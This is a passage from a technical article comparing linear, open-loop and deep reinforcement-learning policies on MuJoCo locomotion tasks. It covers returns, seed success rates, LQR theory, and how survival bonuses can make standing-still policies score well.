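The best linear policies that ARS found had average returns of 365 on Swimmer, 3,909 on Hopper, 6,722 on HalfCheetah, 11,389 on Walker2d, 5,146 on Ant and 11,600 on Humanoid. Each figure is the maximum over all the settings and three seeds, so a typical run scores lower.

On Swimmer, Hopper and Ant, these returns are close to or modestly above those of the linear policies from 2017. On the other three tasks, they are much higher. The Walker2d return is more than twice the 5,234 reached by the natural gradient. It implies an average speed of over 10 m/s, roughly that of the world-record 100-metre sprint, so the policy may rely on unrealistic physics in the simulator. Recht said the best Humanoid policy had a "very goofy gait" that might not work in reality, and attributed this partly to how MuJoCo smooths contacts with the ground.

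ARS compares less favorably with other methods after a fixed number of time steps than it does by episode count. After one million steps on Walker2d, ARS averaged 894, while PPO (proximal policy optimization, a simpler successor to TRPO) reached about 3,500. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, ARS averaged 5,024, against about 11,500 for SAC (soft actor-critic, a deep method that learns from stored experience). ARS did better than SAC on Hopper and Walker2d. Mania and colleagues read the PPO and SAC figures off published graphs, so they are approximate.

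The clearest advantage of ARS was in computing time. On one machine with 48 processors, it took a median of 21 minutes to train a Humanoid policy to a return of 6,000. That is about 16 hours of processor time, compared with 197 to 240 hours for the evolution strategies of Salimans and colleagues. TRPO took about a day. Linear policies take little computation to run, and the rollouts in one iteration don't depend on each other. Workers all hold the same table of random numbers, so they can exchange positions in the table instead of whole perturbation matrices.

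Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, timed a million steps of HalfCheetah training without parallel rollouts. On a CPU, ARS took 5 minutes, PPO took 10 minutes, and SAC took 80 minutes. With a GPU, SAC took 30 minutes.

### How often the search succeeds

Training took so little computation that Mania and colleagues could repeat it with 100 new random seeds, using the settings they had already chosen. On each task except Walker2d, about 70 percent of runs trained a successful policy. On Walker2d, only 20 percent did. Some of the other runs would have succeeded with more iterations, while others got stuck in a poor gait. On Humanoid, the slow seeds produced robots that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. By Recht's count, almost a quarter of the Humanoid runs were slow to train.

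The Walker2d result casts doubt on the episode count for that task. The figure of 24,000 episodes is an average over three runs that all reached the threshold. If each run had a 20 percent chance of success, all three would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Mania and colleagues had tuned the settings on those same three seeds, so the settings probably suited those seeds better than others. Recht warned that researchers can end up tuning to the peculiarities of the random number generator. Users can also plan the number of runs from the success rate. At 70 percent, two runs give a 91 percent chance of at least one good policy, but at 20 percent the same chance requires eleven runs.

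Mania, Guy and Recht emphasized these failures more in the conference version of their paper, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, than in the first version. They wrote that thorough evaluation shows ARS performing worse than the usual three-seed test suggests, and that its linear policies and local search might limit it on harder tasks.

Stable-Baselines3's *ARS* page reports an independent replication that used the original settings, with eight seeds and 20 million steps, on version 3 of three tasks. The average returns were 4,398 on HalfCheetah, 241 on Swimmer and 3,320 on Hopper, which is about two-thirds of the best published returns on the first two and 85 percent on Hopper. An average should fall below a maximum, but the Swimmer average is also below the 325 threshold that Mania and colleagues reached in 100 episodes.

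Raffin and colleagues ran ARS with ten seeds on version 4 of five tasks, also without the survival bonus, and found that a simple open-loop policy compared favourably with it. They stopped each run after a million steps, or 1,000 full episodes, which is enough for Swimmer but far fewer than the 20,000 or more episodes that ARS had needed on Walker2d and Ant.

### Evolution strategies against networks without hidden layers

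If linear policies are good enough, a deep reinforcement learning method should be able to find one when its network has no hidden layers. Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks with Evolution Strategies and Linear Policy Networks* by training PPO and SAC with their usual networks and again with a single linear layer from observations to actions. They also trained linear policies with three classical evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights. All three strategies adapt the size of these changes during training, and two also adapt the shape of the distribution they are drawn from.

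The table gives the highest return in each run, averaged over five runs. The first column of scores shows the best result from three evolution strategies on each task, which slightly favours the evolution strategies.

| Task | Steps (millions) | Linear, evolution strategy | Linear, PPO | Linear, SAC | Network, PPO | Network, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.5 | 315 | 33 | 30 | 62 | 50 |
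| Hopper | 1 | 2,913 | 910 | 138 | 2,938 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 4,873 | 2,254 | 150 | 2,566 | 14,662 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 2,545 | 490 | 766 | 4,003 | 3,790 |
| Ant | 10 | 2,819 | 4,467 | −28 | 2,904 | 6,372 |
| Humanoid | 10 | 830 | 3,561 | 652 | 2,490 | 7,282 |

On four of the six tasks, the evolution strategies found much better linear policies than PPO or SAC. On Ant and Humanoid, linear PPO beat both the evolution strategies and PPO with its full network. This contradicts the paper's summary that the deep methods find successful policies only with much larger networks. SAC fits the summary better, since it failed without hidden layers on all six tasks.

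Several features of the set-up put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. Wong and colleagues removed the survival bonus for the evolution strategies but kept it for PPO and SAC, which affects every task except Swimmer and HalfCheetah. They used settings published for full networks. They do not say whether they also removed the hidden layers from the critic, the part of PPO and SAC that predicts future reward. If they did, the linear runs had worse estimates of future reward as well as a simpler policy.

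The Swimmer gap is probably due more to discounting than to linearity, because PPO and SAC also failed there with full networks. Wong and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 500 steps ahead to less than 1 percent of its value. Raffin and colleagues raised the factor to 0.9999 for this task, following earlier work. Evolution strategies add up the rewards of a whole episode without discounting them.

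HalfCheetah gives the fairest comparison because it has no survival bonus. With three million steps each, the evolution strategies scored 4,873 using a linear policy, PPO scored 2,254 and SAC scored 150.

Wong and colleagues suggested that the return has many local optima as a function of the weights, so gradient methods, which search locally, get stuck, while evolution strategies search more widely at first. The evolution strategies solved CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, in their first few iterations, practically by drawing weights at random. This explanation may hold for PPO and SAC in this experiment, but it is incomplete, because ARS also searches locally, starting from zero and taking small steps, and it finds good linear policies on all six tasks.

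### Whether a good policy exists and whether an algorithm finds it

The linear policies of 2017 were trained with the natural policy gradient, so gradient methods can train linear policies. That work differed from the experiment by Wong and colleagues in its use of the Fisher matrix and in the amount of data. The natural gradient took about 11 million steps to reach its threshold on HalfCheetah, where Wong and colleagues stopped after 3 million, and about 1.5 million steps on Swimmer, three times their limit. No published experiment has separated the effects of these two differences by running the natural gradient and linear PPO with the same data and reward.

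One policy with a high average return over many rollouts is enough to show that a good linear policy exists for a given robot and task. How reliably an algorithm finds such a policy is measured by its success rate, which depends on the seeds, the settings and the amount of data. On Humanoid, the evolution strategies averaged at most 830 with ten million steps, hardly better than falling over. With longer training, several runs found linear policies with returns of about 8,000, above SAC's best. Wong and colleagues concluded that such policies exist, even though their methods don't find them in every run.

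On HalfCheetah, ARS found a linear policy that scored slightly higher than the 2017 RBF policy. The RBF policy's large lead over the linear one in 2017 was therefore due to the training, not to a limit of linear policies. SAC's networks exceed 14,000 on the same task, and no search described here has found a linear policy that scores close to that, but this does not rule one out.

In the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the best linear policy is known exactly, so the result of a search can be compared with it. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Mania and colleagues tested ARS on an unstable three-dimensional example without giving it the equations of motion. ARS found nearly optimal policies, but it needed orders of magnitude more samples than a method that first estimated the equations from data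 and then solved for the policy.

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, worked out when perturbing weights should need less data than perturbing actions. For a policy with $d$ weights, $p$ action entries and episodes of $H$ steps, they proved that the number of samples grows no faster than

$$\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3}\ \text{ for weight perturbations}, \qquad \frac{p^2H^4}{\epsilon^4}\ \text{ for action perturbations},$$

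where $\epsilon$ measures how close the search must get to a point at which the gradient of the return vanishes. Weight perturbations get more expensive as the policy grows, and action perturbations get more expensive as the episode lengthens. Linear policies in thousand-step episodes suit random search on both counts. Going from the 102 weights of a linear HalfCheetah policy to a network with 5,702 raises the first bound about 3,000 times. In experiments on Gym tasks, Vemula and colleagues found that weight perturbations did better as episodes got longer. In a one-step image-classification problem with a large network, action perturbations won.

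These are upper bounds, so either method may do better than its bound. They also cover only how fast a search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, not whether the gait there is good. A humanoid that stands still to collect its survival bonus may be at such a point.

Recent work has mostly used ARS for policies that are small or awkward to differentiate. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) uses it to train a controller modelled on a rat's nervous system, in which some connections must keep a fixed sign and others must not change at all. Random search can reapply these constraints after every update, and it doesn't need derivatives of the neural dynamics or of the simulator's contacts. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search*, Shin and Kim (2020) replaced the task's reward with a score from a network that learns to tell the policy's behaviour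 from an expert's. They reported competitive returns on the MuJoCo tasks with linear policies.

*Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control*, a 2025 study of a four-legged robot, uses ARS to train a linear policy with 12 to 24 inputs. It reports that learning improved when the return was divided by the number of steps in the episode. This plausibly works like removing the survival bonus, because a robot no longer scores higher just for lasting longer. The policy's task is easier than in the six MuJoCo tasks because it adjusts the foot paths of a built-in gait generator instead of setting joint torques.

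Researchers also still train linear layers with gradients. *RANDPOL* (2025) uses PPO's objective to train a walking policy for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Like the 2017 RBF policies, the policy has frozen random features and a trained linear layer, which here outputs 12 joint commands. The critic has the same structure.

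## Why so few parameters are enough

Linear policies reach high returns on all six tasks, with from 16 weights on Swimmer to several thousand on Humanoid. Four features of the tasks could explain why so few are enough: the policy may only need to correct small deviations from one motion, the motion repeats, training covers a narrow range of states, and the observation already contains the joint angles and velocities. Raffin and colleagues tested the role of repetition directly, and Rajeswaran and colleagues partly tested the role of narrow training. The explanations based on small corrections and on the content of the observation rest on control theory and indirect evidence.

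### Feedback near one motion

In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear policy is provably the best policy of any kind. Let $x$ be the deviation from a target state, $u$ the action and $e$ a random disturbance with mean zero. The state follows

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + e_t$$

and each step costs $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the price of deviation and effort. Over a long horizon, the policy with the lowest average cost is

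$$u_t = -Kx_t, \qquad K = (R + B^\top M B)^{-1}B^\top M A$$

where $M$ solves the Riccati equation

$$M = Q + A^\top M A - A^\top M B\,(R + B^\top M B)^{-1}B^\top M A$$

The law is linear because the future cost is a quadratic function of the state, $x^\top M x$ plus a constant, and the action that minimises a quadratic is proportional to the state. Recht points out in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the disturbances raise the cost but do not change $K$. A neural network trained on this problem could at best reproduce $K$.

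Robots are nonlinear, but Recht argues that many systems are close to linear over their operating range. A pendulum balanced upright illustrates both the usefulness of this near-linearity and its limits.

Take a 1 kg weight on a massless 1 m rod, with a motor at the pivot that can produce at most 5 Nm. If $\theta$ is the angle from upright in radians, and friction is negligible, the pendulum obeys

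$$\ddot\theta = 9.81\sin\theta + u$$

Close to upright, $\sin\theta \approx \theta$, so the equation is linear and the continuous-time LQR formulas apply. With equal weights on angle, speed and torque, they give a controller with two parameters, $u = -19.7\,\theta - 6.4\,\dot\theta$. This controller brings the pendulum back from a small lean without overshooting, and less than 6 percent of the lean remains after 1.5 seconds.

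The table shows what happens when the pendulum starts at rest further from upright.

| Lean | Gravity's torque (Nm) | Torque from the linear rule (Nm) | Torque after the 5 Nm limit | Net torque towards upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 20° | 3.4 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 30° | 4.9 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| 40° | 6.3 | 13.7 | 5.0 | −1.3 |

Gravity's torque reaches the motor's 5 Nm limit at about 31 degrees. Beyond that angle, no controller can lift a resting pendulum directly, because of the torque limit rather than the curvature of the sine. Gross, Maywald and colleagues simulated a similar pendulum without a torque limit in *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, and the linear rule seemed to stabilise it from every state.

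A pendulum more than 31 degrees from upright has to swing up. If it starts at rest at the bottom and the motor applies its full 5 Nm, it rises about 65 degrees and stalls. If the motor then reverses, the return swing gains enough energy to carry the pendulum over the top. The linear rule never reverses the motor in this region because its output stays far above 5 Nm in one direction. The pendulum therefore swings between the bottom and 65 degrees until friction stops it.

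*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives a rule for swinging a pendulum up: $u = -k\,\dot\theta\,(E - E_d)$, where $E$ is the pendulum's energy and $E_d$ is its energy when balanced upright. The motor pushes in the direction of motion when the energy is too low and against it when the energy is too high. This rule has only one parameter, but it isn't linear in the angle and speed. It also cannot hold the pendulum at the top, so a linear rule has to take over there.

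Gross and colleagues built this combination on a real pendulum whose torque limit was half the maximum torque from gravity, almost the same ratio as in the example. The linear rule took over about 75 degrees from upright, while the pendulum was rising at 4.4 radians per second, and balanced it. The 31-degree limit therefore applies only to a pendulum at rest, and the basin of attraction is wider for a pendulum already moving toward upright.

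CartPole, the pole-balancing task, needs similarly few parameters. *Local policy search with Bayesian optimization* (2021) uses a policy with four weights, one for each state variable, and the sign of the weighted sum determines which way to push the cart.

The argument is weaker for a walking robot. Near a steady gait, small deviations behave approximately linearly between foot contacts, but $A$ and $B$ change during the stride. LQR theory therefore gives a different $K$ for each moment of the stride, whereas a linear policy uses one matrix throughout. The theory makes it plausible that simple corrections work, but it doesn't predict that a single matrix is enough.

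Measurements on Cassie, a two-legged robot, give this explanation some indirect support. *Bridging Model-based Safety and Model-free Reinforcement Learning through System Identification* (2022) fitted linear models to the robot's inputs and outputs under four learned policies. The fit was reasonably good for the well-trained policies and worst for one whose training had not converged. This held across different rewards and network structures, although no reward had encouraged linear behaviour. However, the fit was good only up to 0.6 Hz, or for cycles longer than about 1.7 seconds. The linear models also describe the robot and its policy together, so a network may have produced the linear behaviour by compensating for nonlinear mechanics, which a linear policy could not necessarily do.

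### Where the rhythm comes from

Balancing means returning to one state, but a gait has to keep moving, and a purely linear system can't produce a stable gait. With a linear policy and no disturbances, the LQR system becomes $x_{t+1} = (A - BK)x_t$. Any trajectory that satisfies this equation still satisfies it when scaled to twice or half the size. A repeating motion could therefore occur at any size, and nothing would bring a shortened stride back to its normal length. Adding a constant term to the policy moves the centre of these motions but doesn't change the argument. *Nonlinear oscillations*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, likewise describes a limit cycle as an isolated closed trajectory and states that the closed orbits of a linear system are never isolated.

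A linear policy can still produce a stable rhythm, or limit cycle, in the simulator because the robot, the ground and the motor limits are not linear. Torque limits alone can be enough. In a simple example, a 1 kg mass is attached to a spring of stiffness 1 N/m, with friction of 0.2 N per m/s. A motor pushes in the direction of motion with 1 N per m/s, up to a maximum of 1 N. In small swings, the motor adds more energy than friction removes, so the swings grow. Large swings shrink because the motor reaches its limit while friction keeps rising with speed. With one feedback weight and a force limit, the mass settles into swings of about 6 m either side of the centre from any start except complete rest.

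Contacts can do the same. *Rimless Wheel Locomotion* (Chyou, 2011) describes how a rimless wheel, a hub with evenly spaced spokes and no rim, settles into a stable limit cycle on a suitable slope without any control. Gravity adds the same energy with every step, while each spoke's impact removes a fixed fraction of the wheel's kinetic energy. A fast wheel therefore loses more energy than it gains and slows down, while a slow one speeds up.

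In *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker*, Tedrake, Zhang and colleagues (2004) added motors to a walking robot with very few joints and a body that already tended to walk. The resulting robot could walk stably in three dimensions. If the body supplies most of a gait, the controller has less to do and may need fewer parameters.

The six MuJoCo robots were not designed as passive walkers, so how much their bodies contribute is uncertain. With a linear policy, a stable gait has to rely on something nonlinear in the simulation, which could be the torque limits, the mechanics of the jointed body, contact with the ground or, for Swimmer, fluid resistance. Which of these matters most on each task is an open question.

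### A timetable instead of feedback

If a gait is a repeating motion, a controller might produce it by following a timetable. Raffin and colleagues gave each joint an oscillator that sets its target angle:

$$q_i^{\text{des}}(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i$$

$$\dot\theta_i(t) = \begin{cases}\omega_{\text{swing}} & \text{if } \sin\big(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i\big) > 0\\ \omega_{\text{stance}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

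For joint $i$, $a_i$ is the size of the movement, $b_i$ its centre, $\theta_i$ the phase of the oscillator, and $\varphi_i$ a shift that determines whether the joint moves early or late relative to the others. All joints share the two frequencies, which let one half of the cycle run faster than the other. No term depends on the robot's state, so a computer could work out every target before the episode starts.

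CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its search distribution, tuned these parameters using only each episode's return. The search ranges imply 3 parameters for Swimmer, 7 for Hopper, 19 each for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and 25 for Ant. By Raffin and colleagues' count, these policies have on average 7 times fewer parameters than those used with ARS, 800 times fewer than with PPO and 27,000 times fewer than with SAC.

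These counts leave out some choices that people made. The sine shape is prior knowledge about locomotion, and the search ranges differ between tasks. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller also turns the targets into torques:

$$u_i = k_p\,(q_i^{\text{des}} - q_i) - k_d\,\dot q_i$$

The PD controller uses each joint's angle and velocity, and its two gains were fixed in advance for each task. The full system is therefore a small linear feedback rule with a moving target. Raffin and colleagues treat the PD controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually accept position commands. They noticed the resulting torques looked periodic and suggested that extra oscillators might replace the PD controller, but did not try it. "Open-loop" here means that the policy sets joint targets without using the state of the joints or the torso's height, tilt or speed.

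The table gives average returns over ten seeds. Each method had one million steps, except in the column for the longer open-loop run. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an older deep method that, like SAC, learns from stored experience.

| Task | Open-loop | Open-loop, 3 million steps | ARS | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 267 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
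| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 444 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 1,241 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |

With one million steps, the open-loop policy beats PPO on three of the five tasks and SAC only on Swimmer. Overall, Raffin and colleagues judge it comparable to PPO, better than ARS and DDPG, and worse than SAC. Training it on HalfCheetah took two minutes on a CPU.

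The Swimmer and HalfCheetah results are the most convincing because those tasks have no survival bonus. The Swimmer return is close to the roughly 365 that the best linear policies reach. The HalfCheetah return means that a robot following a timetable averages at least 2.4 m/s, or 4 m/s after the longer search. On Ant, a robot that stands still for the whole episode collects about 1,000 points, so a return of 1,235 may reflect very little walking. The return of 2,130 after three million steps is much better evidence.

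Some of the numbers may be wrong. PPO's mean and standard error are the same on Hopper as on Walker2d, which could be a copying mistake. The standard error of the open-loop Walker2d return is 27 in one table and 261 in another.

Raffin and colleagues also removed parts of the oscillators to find out which parameters matter. Without phase shifts, the Swimmer return fell from 356 to −82, because both joints bend in unison and the robot drifts backwards. The HalfCheetah return dropped only from 2,400 to 2,245, partly because a negative amplitude can still make one joint move opposite to another. A single frequency was enough for Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, but it lowered the Hopper return from 1,241 to 986 and the Walker2d return from 1,508 to 1,140.

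The smallest working example is a short script for Swimmer. Both joints follow a sine wave at 0.62 cycles per second, and one joint trails the other by a twentieth of a cycle. Apart from the PD gains, the stroke has only two parameters, the frequency and the lag.

These experiments show that a simple periodic motion can earn a substantial return. A linear policy has no clock, though, so it needs another way to keep time. Joint readings can serve this purpose. Suppose one joint follows $q = \sin\omega t$, so that its velocity is $\dot q = \omega\cos\omega t$. Then

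$$\sin(\omega t + \varphi) = \cos\varphi\; q + \frac{\sin\varphi}{\omega}\;\dot q$$

With two weights, a linear policy can turn the motion of one joint into a sine wave with any phase shift for another joint. Once the robot is moving rhythmically, the policy can therefore coordinate the joints much as the oscillators do. Whether trained linear policies work this way is untested.

### What the timetable costs and saves

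Raffin and colleagues tested the trained policies with errors in the first entry of the observation. They added random noise of varying strength or fixed the reading at 0 or 5. SAC's performance fell quickly. PPO and ARS held up best among the trained policies that read sensors, but they also lost performance.

The open-loop policy was unaffected because it does not use that reading. Its PD controller uses joint readings, but the tests left those intact, so the result doesn't show that the whole system tolerates faulty joint sensors.

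SAC trained with noise on the same sensor reading learned to ignore it and kept its performance. This suggests that a policy can do well on these tasks without that sensor, even though ordinary SAC had come to depend on it. A large network can use inputs that the task does not require, so its size is a poor guide to how much information a gait needs.

In a separate test, the simulator pushed the robots with a force of 5 N in random directions. Each step had a 5 percent chance of a push, or about 50 pushes per episode. The pushes reduced the open-loop policy's performance. Raffin and colleagues accept this as a basic limit, because an open-loop policy continues unchanged after a stumble and can't recover from a fall. They propose combining open-loop control with feedback.

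Raffin and colleagues then moved from simulation to a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with eight joints and a spring between each motor and limb. The simulation modelled the springs but not the motor dynamics. SAC and the open-loop search each had one million steps to maximise forward distance in five-second episodes. Both controllers set joint targets, and SAC observed the joint angles and velocities. They did not vary the physics during training or add reward terms for smooth movement.

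| Controller | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Open-loop | 0.55 | 0.36 |

On the real robot, the open-loop policy kept about two-thirds of its simulated speed, while SAC kept 5 percent. SAC had learned rapidly changing commands that worked in simulation but made the real robot jerk and could have damaged its motors. The open-loop policy avoids this because its commands follow sine waves, which are smooth. The test covers only one robot and ten episodes per controller, and SAC went without the measures engineers normally use to help a policy transfer. It shows that restricting a policy can rule out some bad solutions, but it doesn't show that networks generally fail on real robots.

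### Narrow starts and early endings

A simple function can fit almost any smooth function over a small enough region. If $\pi$ is a good nonlinear policy and $s_0$ is a typical state, then nearby

$$\pi(s) \approx \pi(s_0) + J\,(s - s_0)$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $\pi$ at $s_0$. The right-hand side is a linear policy with a constant term. Its error grows roughly with the square of the distance from $s_0$, so it may work well for one set of states and badly for a wider one.

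As Rajeswaran and colleagues argued, small starting noise and early termination keep the robot in a narrow range of states. At Hopper's tilt limit of 0.2 radians, replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ overstates the effect of gravity by less than 1 percent, compared with 19 percent at Walker2d's limit of 1 radian.

The torso's tilt is only part of the state, however. Knees and hips swing through large angles in an ordinary stride, and the forces change abruptly when a foot lands. Starting from a narrow range of states and terminating episodes early reduce the situations a policy has to handle, but the physics of a gait is still nonlinear.

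Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the effect of a wider region of states with a modified walker. It started some episodes lying on the ground, and falling did not end an episode, so the policy had to learn to get up as well as to walk. A linear policy managed both, but its gait was less efficient than those of the larger policies. Returns rose with the number of random features. The policy with 500 features did best, followed by the neural network.

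Extra capacity helped once the region was wider, which supports the idea that simple policies benefit from narrow tasks. The comparison with the pendulum is limited, because no single linear rule can both swing the weak-motored pendulum up from rest and balance it at the top, but one linear policy got the fallen walker up and made it walk. This may be because a walker can push against the floor. Even on the harder task, the best policy had only about 3,000 trained weights.

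Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the reward and some of the robot's physical properties along with the starting states, though, and their curves average only three seeds. To isolate the effect of the starting states, an experiment would need to widen only their range and measure whether the gap between linear policies and networks grows.

Early termination cannot fully explain why so few parameters are enough, because linear policies also score well on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early and the starting noise is comparatively large. HalfCheetah is also the task on which recent networks outperform linear policies by the widest margin. Extra capacity may help more when a robot can reach more states, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence for it.

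### Observations that need no interpretation

LQR assumes that the controller can observe the full state, and the MuJoCo tasks come close to this. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that, for most of them, the observation is the state in relative coordinates: joint positions, joint velocities and sometimes contact information. The policy doesn't have to find a leg in a camera image or estimate the leg's speed.

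If the pendulum's controller has the angle but not the speed, the linear rule reduces to $u = -19.7\,\theta$. Near upright, the pendulum then obeys $\ddot\theta \approx -9.9\,\theta$ and swings back and forth with a period of two seconds. Without friction, the swings never shrink. Changing the weight doesn't help, because no multiple of the angle provides damping.

Missing velocities are fairly easy to replace. The difference between two successive angles approximates the speed, so a linear policy that receives the last two readings can balance the pendulum with the same number of weights. Camera images are harder to use because the joint angles are a complicated function of the pixels, and a matrix applied directly to the image generally can't recover them. A network would be useful for images even if the best action were a linear function of the angles and speeds.

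Recht reports that methods which learn control from pixels need more data than the same methods given the state. He favours first finding a good controller using the state, then training a network to map sensor readings to that controller's actions. Much of that network's capacity goes into perception, which the standard locomotion tasks do not involve.

Full observations may help keep locomotion policies small, but the experiments with linear policies do not measure this effect. Neither Rajeswaran and colleagues nor Mania and colleagues trained linear policies with the velocities removed or with images as input. Their linear policies earned high returns, which shows that a matrix can control these robots when the simulator supplies the relevant physical quantities directly.

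## What a simple policy's score says about a benchmark

A linear policy that scores 5,280 on Humanoid may be walking slowly, running and then falling over, or doing little more than standing. The return combines rewards for speed and for staying up, so very different motions can earn the same total. Judging a task by a simple policy's score therefore requires knowing how the robot moved.

### The Humanoid threshold

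Humanoid gives a survival bonus of 5 points per step, or 5,000 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. Rajeswaran and colleagues set their threshold for this task at 5,280, so a robot that stays up for the whole episode needs only 280 points from movement. Each metre per second of forward speed adds 1.25 points per step. Ignoring penalties, 280 points requires an average speed of 0.22 m/s, or 3.4 metres over the 15-second episode.

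A robot that walks at 2 m/s and falls after 704 steps (21 metres) also scores 5,280, because it earns 7.5 points per step until it falls.

Mania and colleagues wrote that neither this threshold nor an earlier one of 2,500 was meaningful for locomotion. A robot reaches 2,500 by standing still for half an episode. They also pointed out that a robot can stand until the end of the episode, topple forward, and score more than 5,000. Their own threshold of 6,000 requires a robot that never falls to average at least 0.8 m/s, a slow walk.

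Rajeswaran and colleagues looked at policies with the threshold scores and judged them proficient at the task. This answers the objection that a policy could pass the threshold by standing still, but only for their own policies. Another method could still pass that way, and ARS did find standing policies until Mania and colleagues removed the survival bonus from training.

The bonus also makes policies look more alike than they are. In the 2017 results, the RBF policy's Humanoid return was 6 percent higher than the linear policy's (6,849 against 6,440). If both robots stayed up throughout, each return includes a bonus of 5,000. Without it, the RBF policy's return is 28 percent higher (1,849 against 1,440).

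### How to read a reported return

The following checks go from arithmetic on published numbers to new training runs.

1. Subtract the survival bonus, which is the bonus per step times the average episode length. If a paper gives only the return, assume full episodes and treat the result as a rough estimate.
2. Find the distance travelled. If it is missing, estimate it from the remaining reward, as shown below.
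3. Watch several rollouts. Some of the Humanoid policies that ARS found hopped on one leg or walked backwards, which neither the return nor the distance would show.
4. Train a linear policy and an open-loop policy on the same version of the task. If a complicated method scores no higher than a timetable of sine waves, its return is no evidence that it learned to use feedback.
5. Repeat the training with many random seeds, and report how many runs succeeded and how many settings were tried beforehand.

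For the second check, let $\Delta t$ be the length of a time step and $w$ the reward per step for each metre per second. Then

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\Delta t}{w}\,\big(\text{return} - \text{survival bonus} + \text{penalties}\big)$$

The weight $w$ is 1.25 for Humanoid and 1 for the other five tasks. The time step is 0.008 seconds for Hopper and Walker2d, 0.015 for Humanoid, 0.04 for Swimmer, and 0.05 for HalfCheetah and Ant. For example, a Walker2d return of 1,389 over a full episode corresponds to about 3.1 metres of forward travel.

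The last check includes the number of settings because a reported sample count can leave out the samples used for tuning, which may be most of the total. Mania and colleagues illustrate this with a family of simple one-dimensional functions that all have their minimum at the same point. A researcher fixes the random seed, tries about a thousand step sizes, and finds one that lands within 0.001 of the minimum in a single step. The researcher could then report that the algorithm needs one sample, although finding the step size took about a thousand. The same step size might fail on a new function.

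They therefore treat a simulated task as one instance of a problem and recommend tuning on some instances and evaluating on others. The six locomotion tasks make this difficult, since each consists of one robot on flat ground. Mania and colleagues checked how much the choice of settings mattered for ARS and found that the success rate across all the settings they tried was similar to the success rate across 100 seeds with good settings.

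### Code to Control: high returns with little movement

A recent experiment shows why the return and the distance belong side by side. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a language model write the features of a policy and used ARS to fit a matrix from those features to motor torques. The policy is

$$a = \text{clip}\big(W\hat\phi(o,t),\ a_{\min},\ a_{\max}\big)$$

where $o$ is the observation, $t$ is the time step and $\hat\phi$ is the list of normalised features. The clip keeps each torque within the motor's limits.

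The language model receives a description of the observation and sample transitions from random actions, but no equations of motion or demonstrations. It writes a set of short programs that each compute one quantity, such as body posture, the asymmetry between two limbs, or a sine wave of time. ARS then fits $W$ using only episode returns. Ahmed and colleagues repeat this for six independently written feature sets per task and keep the best controller.

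The table gives their median returns and the distances they report. It also includes the open-loop returns Raffin and colleagues obtained after three million steps, and the best linear policies ARS found in 2018.

| Task | Return | Survival bonus included | Distance (m) | Open-loop return | Best linear return (ARS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 321 | 0 | 12.83 | 357 | 365 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,959 | 0 | 212.55 | 4,003 | 6,722 |
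| Hopper | 1,155 | 1,000 | 1.46 | 2,056 | 3,909 |
| Walker2d | 1,389 | 1,000 | 3.12 | 2,500 | 11,389 |
| Humanoid | 473 | 512 | −0.44 | Not tested | 11,600 |

The cheetah runs at 4.25 m/s for 50 seconds and the swimmer makes steady progress, so their returns reflect real locomotion. The hopper stays up for 8 seconds but advances less than a metre and a half. The humanoid's 512 bonus points come from about 102 steps, or 1.5 seconds, in which it drifts backwards and then falls.

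The comparisons with other methods need the same correction. On Humanoid, *Code to Control* scored 473. Two methods in which a language model writes a physics model and a planner uses it to choose actions scored 299 and 154. Staying upright for about 35 more steps, or half a second, would make up the difference between 299 and 473. On Ant, *Code to Control* scored 1,004, slightly above the 998 of an older deep method, but an ant that stands still for the whole episode scores about 1,000.

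Ahmed and colleagues themselves warn that controllers can earn a substantial return while moving very little. Their claim that the method scales to complex locomotion has good support on HalfCheetah but almost none on Humanoid. The survival bonus may explain why the hopper stands still. It had the same effect in earlier ARS runs, and they describe fitting the matrix to the full episode return, which would include that bonus.

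With the written features, the return is also lower than that of the open-loop policies, which follow a fixed schedule of joint angles. It is slightly lower even on HalfCheetah, and little more than half as high on Hopper and Walker2d. The task versions and amounts of training may differ, so small gaps mean little, but the returns alone give no reason to think that the written features help.

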